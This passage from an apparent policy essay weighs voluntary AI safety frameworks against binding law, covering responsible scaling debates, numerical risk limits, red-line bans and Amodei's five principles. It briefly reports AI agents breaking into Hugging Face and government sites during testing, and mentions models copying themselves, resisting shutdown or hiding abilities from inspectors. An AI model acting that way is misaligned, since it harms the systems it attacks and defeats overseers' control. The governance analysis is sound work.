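The third premise is the most doubtful, because the developer has an interest in the result. Suppose a company sets a threshold of 60 on some test, its new model scores 65, and it raises the threshold to 80. The published change would look the same whether the company had learned that the test was too easy or wanted to release the model.

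Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that Congress can take several years to act. An agency can act much faster. Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026) reports that in June the US Department of Commerce suspended access to two Anthropic models within days of their release, and lifted the restriction three weeks later. The department relied on export controls and its own judgement, so its decisions were fast but hard for companies to predict. An agency with the power to revise published thresholds could be both fast and predictable.

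Immature measurement is therefore a good reason to keep detailed thresholds out of statutes, but a weaker reason to give the developer sole control of them. The fourth premise applies better to statutes than to company terms, because OpenAI has updated its usage policy 14 times since 2021.

Karnofsky suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list and eventually resolve important open questions. The second test is more useful, since a company could revise its framework every month and weaken it each time. OpenAI did poorly on the second test when it reached its Critical level without having specified the safeguards for it.

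### Candour and liability

A third argument concerns honesty. It is also a reconstruction, although Williams and Freund give part of the reasoning behind it:

1. A company writes more candidly when a document exposes it to less liability.
2. The public needs candid information about dangerous models.
3. A voluntary framework exposes the company to less liability than a document that the law enforces.
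4. The public therefore benefits if companies keep a voluntary document apart from their legal ones.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is evidence against the first premise. The public version of its August Risk Report, published under its voluntary policy, did not show how close the acceleration was to twofold. The company was much more candid in its November prospectus, where investors could sue over a misleading omission. Liability may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic had also gathered three more months of evidence.

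The premise is easier to defend if it covers only promises and admissions that burden the company. Anthropic's old policy, for example, discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold. But that pressure came from the burdens that would follow an honest finding, and it existed even though the policy was voluntary.

Liability for a false statement has the opposite effect, because it makes lying more expensive. Suppose a company is confident that its filter stops 99% of attacks and hopes to reach 99.9%. If a regulator can fine it for missing a target, it will publish a target of 99%. If the regulator can fine it only for misreporting results, it can safely publish the 99.9% target and the true result.

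Anthropic uses some of this reasoning in its roadmap, whose targets it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The risk of liability may also help explain why it wrote a separate compliance framework for California. The candour argument therefore supports treating goals more leniently than statements of fact. A company could do that within one document, or a legislature within one law.

### Harm without a rule-breaker

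The fourth argument starts from cases such as the Hugging Face break-in, where no customer misused anything. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, make the case for the first three premises but don't draw the conclusion:

1. Some serious harms occur although no user has broken a rule.
2. A prohibition on users can't prevent those harms.
3. Developers therefore need duties about how they build and test models.
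4. A framework that the developer writes is the right place for those duties.

MacCarthy and Beier stress that the incidents of summer 2026 happened during research and testing, before any outside customer had access to the models. The targets included government websites in Australia and the United States. MacCarthy and Beier also cite a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. That number suggests that the Hugging Face case was not isolated, though it doesn't show how many of the incidents did damage.

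Critics can use the same facts against the fourth premise, since OpenAI already had a framework when its agents broke into Hugging Face. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the development of scientifically based protocols for AI research. A law could also flatly prohibit developers from particular conduct, such as running a hacking test on machines with an unmonitored internet connection.

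The best defence of the premise is that the company's engineers know the details a safe test depends on and can update the procedure when those details change. They include how the company's network is set up, which alarms it uses and who can stop the run.

*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), which compares Anthropic's first policy with UK government guidance, explains that Anthropic based its original AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels. A biological laboratory writes its own procedures but does not define the biosafety levels. If AI developers followed this model, they would keep their own safety documents, but someone else would decide how much protection was enough.

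This argument makes a strong case for rules that bind developers. It makes a much weaker case for letting developers choose those rules.

### The debate of October 2023

Within weeks of Anthropic's first policy, supporters and critics were arguing about how frameworks relate to law. Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, presented voluntary frameworks as a route to binding law. He disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft the policy.

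Hubinger addressed people who wanted to pause AI development. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop, he argued, must have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should campaign to have that condition written into a framework. He expected events to go as follows:

1. Companies promise to stop making models more capable when the models reach stated abilities, and to resume only after meeting safety targets.
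2. Governments use these promises as the basis for hard regulation.
3. Researchers learn to understand models from the inside, well enough to rule out hidden dangerous aims.
4. Governments require that kind of evidence before a company goes beyond models that might be able to take control from humans. If nobody can provide it, companies have to stop.

Hubinger thought developers could reliably test whether a model was able to do something dangerous if it tried, but he did not think anyone yet knew how to test whether it would try. The plan therefore deliberately left the later safety tests blank in early policies, for researchers to fill in.

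He also had political reasons for starting with companies. Companies and governments give up possible future gains more easily than present ones, so they would accept strict conditions on models that didn't exist yet. Once 80% of companies had committed to safety standards, governments could easily deal with the remaining 20%.

That month Simeon Campos, who had spent about ten months working on AI standards, reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He expected frameworks to be harmful by default, and thought they gave a misleadingly reassuring picture of the risks and let companies make weak commitments within an impressive structure.

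Campos proposed renaming responsible scaling policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments". Each company would begin its document by stating that it couldn't show its commitments were enough to manage catastrophic risks, and that governments should not adopt them as public policy. It would also refer readers to a second document describing the regulation it thought would be sufficient. This conflicted with the second step of Hubinger's plan.

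Paul Christiano, who had done much to develop the idea of these policies, took a position between the two. In *Thoughts on Responsible Scaling Policies and Regulation* (2023), he wrote that good policies could dramatically reduce risk. He thought even a preliminary policy helped, because it made protective measures urgent and made a pause more likely if those measures weren't ready. But he did not consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation.

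Later events partly support both sides. At least twelve companies published frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union then based laws on them, much as Hubinger had hoped. But no existing law contains the hard stop that his plan needed. The two state laws let developers choose their own thresholds, which is close to what Campos feared.

At the start of 2025, one reader commented on Hubinger's post that the plan looked worse than it had in 2023, because even Anthropic had not yet specified its next level of safeguards and lasting regulation seemed unlikely to arrive soon. The reader thought that voluntary policies were not "pauses done right", though policies imposed by regulation might be. Hubinger replied that regulation had always been the second step of his plan.

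It is hard to tell whether the voluntary frameworks delayed stronger laws, because nobody can observe what legislatures would have done without them. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic and other safety advocates had mostly asked for transparency laws, controls on chip exports and better data on jobs. He called these measures insufficient but said they "have felt like all that was possible". If he was right, political constraints delayed stronger laws more than the frameworks did.

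But companies also influence what is politically possible. Williams and Freund argued in March that if Anthropic believed only collective action could solve the problem, then by its own logic it should have been pushing harder for regulation.

### Numerical risk limits

Campos also had a technical objection, which applies to any capability threshold, voluntary or legal. In ordinary risk management, an organisation first decides how likely and how severe a harm it will accept, then estimates the actual risk and adds safeguards until the estimate falls below that limit. A framework normally has no such figure, so nobody can calculate whether its safeguards are enough.

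Nuclear power provides an example of a numerical limit. According to figures that Campos quotes, the US regulator requires reactor designs to have no more than one expected case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. US utilities ask for one in 100,000 years, and the best operating plants achieve about one in a million years.

For AI, Campos wanted a group of experts to estimate the probability of each step towards a disaster. For example, they might estimate how likely a particular state is to steal a model's weights in a given year, how likely the stolen model is to leak, and how likely someone is to build a biological weapon with the leaked model. If the estimates were 10%, 20% and 1%, the chance of the whole sequence would be 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. A company with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would have to improve its security.

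Anderson-Samways and colleagues looked for suitable limits in other industries. They cited a survey in which the maximum tolerated frequency of accidents that kill at least 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. They tentatively proposed that Anthropic set its ASL-4 threshold within this range and its ASL-3 threshold 100 times lower. These figures would apply to the risk before safeguards, so they would determine when a model needed more protection.

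Anderson-Samways and colleagues also objected to measuring AI risk against other risks. At the time, one of Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 thresholds was the point at which AI misuse added about as much risk as already existed without AI. They cited research that put the existing chance of a biological catastrophe at around 1 in 100 a year. A model that added that much risk would create 100 times as much as the loosest limit in the survey allows. Over ten years, it would carry a 9.6% chance of catastrophe (1 − 0.99¹⁰), compared with about 0.1% at the limit.

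A second problem with relative thresholds is that studies disagree about how much danger already exists, so a company could pick the study that suited it. Anderson-Samways and colleagues therefore thought that a government or industry body should eventually set standard figures.

The main difficulty is that nobody could easily check whether a company had met such a limit. If the true risk were 1 in 100 a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that the risk was as low as 1 in 10,000. Estimates of the risk would also depend on judgements about terrorists and foreign governments, which no test of the model can provide.

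Campos anticipated this objection, arguing that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had few accidents to learn from and that their methods improved with practice. The comparison only partly supports him, because engineers could test pumps and valves separately and calculate how often they would fail together, while nobody understands the parts of a large AI model that well.

Campos accepted this difference but thought it counted against the developers. In risk management, he wrote, saying "we don't know" is a failure. The disagreement is mostly about who bears the burden of proof. In his view, a developer must stop when it can't estimate the risk, so a developer that thinks it can responsibly continue under uncertainty will reject the limit, however well chosen the number is.

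Rough estimates would still be worth publishing, because critics can ask why a company put the chance of a leak at 20% rather than 50%, whereas a claim that the risk is "low" gives them little to question. Basing a legal limit on such estimates would be harder to defend, because a company could comply by choosing optimistic experts.

### Why a framework may deserve less weight

Even if frameworks and prohibitions need separate rules, they may not deserve equal weight. A rule is most useful when the person it binds would rather not follow it. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause before the company had ever had to act on it, which is good evidence that a framework can fail when it is most needed.

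MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* quotes a broader complaint from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. The office said major AI companies had stated that they would halt or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, but "none of these companies have taken meaningful steps to back up these words". This is overstated, since OpenAI paused some of its training in August, though OpenAI itself decided when to resume.

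A framework can still work as a rule inside the company. Anthropic calls this an "internal forcing function", meaning that staff had to treat certain safeguards as launch requirements. An engineer can't rewrite the framework to allow a release, but the chief executive and the board can, so it binds staff much more than the people who make the largest decisions.

Separate documents also allow a company to move a risk to whichever one is weaker. OpenAI's decision to take persuasion out of its framework had this effect. Readers would find no condition on persuasion in the new framework and wouldn't learn from the usage policy that there had been one.

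Moving a risk from one document to another is sometimes reasonable. A law could keep the documents separate but require each developer to publish a single list of serious risks, stating which document covers each one and the reason for any change. An outside reviewer could then check whether a risk had lost a safeguard when it was moved.

### Dangers that may need a flat ban

A framework normally treats a dangerous ability as acceptable once the safeguards are good enough. Some people think certain systems and uses would be unacceptable no matter what safeguards were in place. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree on international prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

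The Call's organisers suggested two kinds of red line. One would forbid human uses of AI, such as letting it control nuclear weapons or carry out mass surveillance. The other would forbid certain systems or behaviours, such as an AI that copies itself without human authorisation or that nobody can shut down. Governments would put both kinds in a single agreement, which supporters of a separate class of document want to avoid.

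The two kinds of ban would still need different evidence. An inspector could establish that a government had given an AI system authority to launch missiles without measuring the system's capabilities. To enforce a ban on systems that can copy themselves, the inspector would need a test of that ability, and a model might hide it. The Call is therefore a good example of separate rules in one document. It would also cover some harms that are no user's fault, because the developer could be the one breaking a ban on system behaviour.

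Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest version in the United States in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. Advanced AI development would also pause until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which said the bill was unlikely to pass the then Republican-controlled Congress.

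A flat ban doesn't avoid the problem of measurement, as the bill's definition shows. The definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Existing models already outperform most people at many mental tasks, so a court might have to decide how many tasks make a broad range and which humans to use for comparison.

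That uncertainty matters more here than in a voluntary framework, because people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years and their company could lose its right to exist. Supporters can answer that a vague boundary is safer if it makes companies stop well short of it. That is reasonable if superintelligence could end human control, but the vagueness would also stop companies from building some harmless and useful systems.

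### Separate documents with a legal minimum

An option between voluntary frameworks and a ban is to keep the documents separate but have the law set their minimum content and require outside review. Dario Amodei's five principles of November 2026 are the most detailed proposal of this kind from the head of a frontier developer. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also considers self-regulation insufficient. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his reason is that a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public.

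The principles would apply only to frontier companies:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release, and reports serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
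3. Outside evaluators work within each company and have access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
4. A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it uses a significantly more capable model to help build later frontier models. Safety work would probably be exempt.
5. A qualified agency sets capability thresholds and the protections that go with them, and blocks models that reach a threshold without those protections.

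The fifth principle would change frameworks the most, because an agency rather than the developer would choose the thresholds and safeguards. A company could still write a stricter framework for itself. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed column, notes that the agency's power would not be limited to models that pose an imminent risk. Anthropic's leaked draft bill had included that limit.

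To see what the waiting period would do, suppose a new generation of models takes 120 days to build and each generation halves the time needed for the next. Without a wait, a company would build six generations in about 236 days, and the sixth would take less than four days. With a 60-day wait between generations, the same six would take about 536 days. No later generation could follow in less than 60 days, however good the models became.

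Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI still considered the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and thought the plan would allow AI progress to accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The example supports him to some extent, because a 60-day wait still allows nearly six generations a year if each takes very little time to build. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait, so much would depend on how quickly the agency noticed the acceleration.

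Outside review also has weaknesses. Thezvi worries that companies will game compulsory risk assessments, and reports that they have not given embedded evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies because they want to protect their intellectual property. A statute could solve part of the access problem by requiring full access and punishing evaluators who leak secrets.

Common Dreams also reports a more basic objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project. They argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, and that companies could then continue dangerous work with official approval.

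Supporters of voluntary frameworks cite immature measurement as an argument for flexibility, but it is also an argument against approving models at all. The strength of this objection would depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the company had to show that a model was safe, inconclusive tests would prevent its approval, and Amodei's system could come close to the pause he rejects.

His plan and the Sanders–Casar bill differ most on what happens before anyone has settled such questions:

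| | Amodei's principles | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced development before the rules are ready | Continues | Pauses |
| Superintelligence | No permanent ban | Permanent ban |
| Who sets the limits | A qualified agency | Congress for the ban, a new federal agency for other advanced systems |
| Main consequence | The government blocks the model, and companies remain liable for careless harm | Up to 20 years in prison, and dissolution of the company |

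Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked much of Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it, because the company's lobbyists had so far promoted only the much weaker draft bill. He proposed testing this by writing the strong federal bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

Anthropic has started to follow some of the principles voluntarily. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. But Diario TI reports that Amodei describes such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

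Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more gradual route in July 2026. Observer reports that he wants a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under a federal regulator. Developers would at first submit their models for review voluntarily. Once the process was shown to work, review would become a condition of selling in the market. This resembles Hubinger's 2023 plan, except that an outside body would examine the models from the start. Its success would depend on someone having the power to make review compulsory, even if the companies funding it preferred otherwise.
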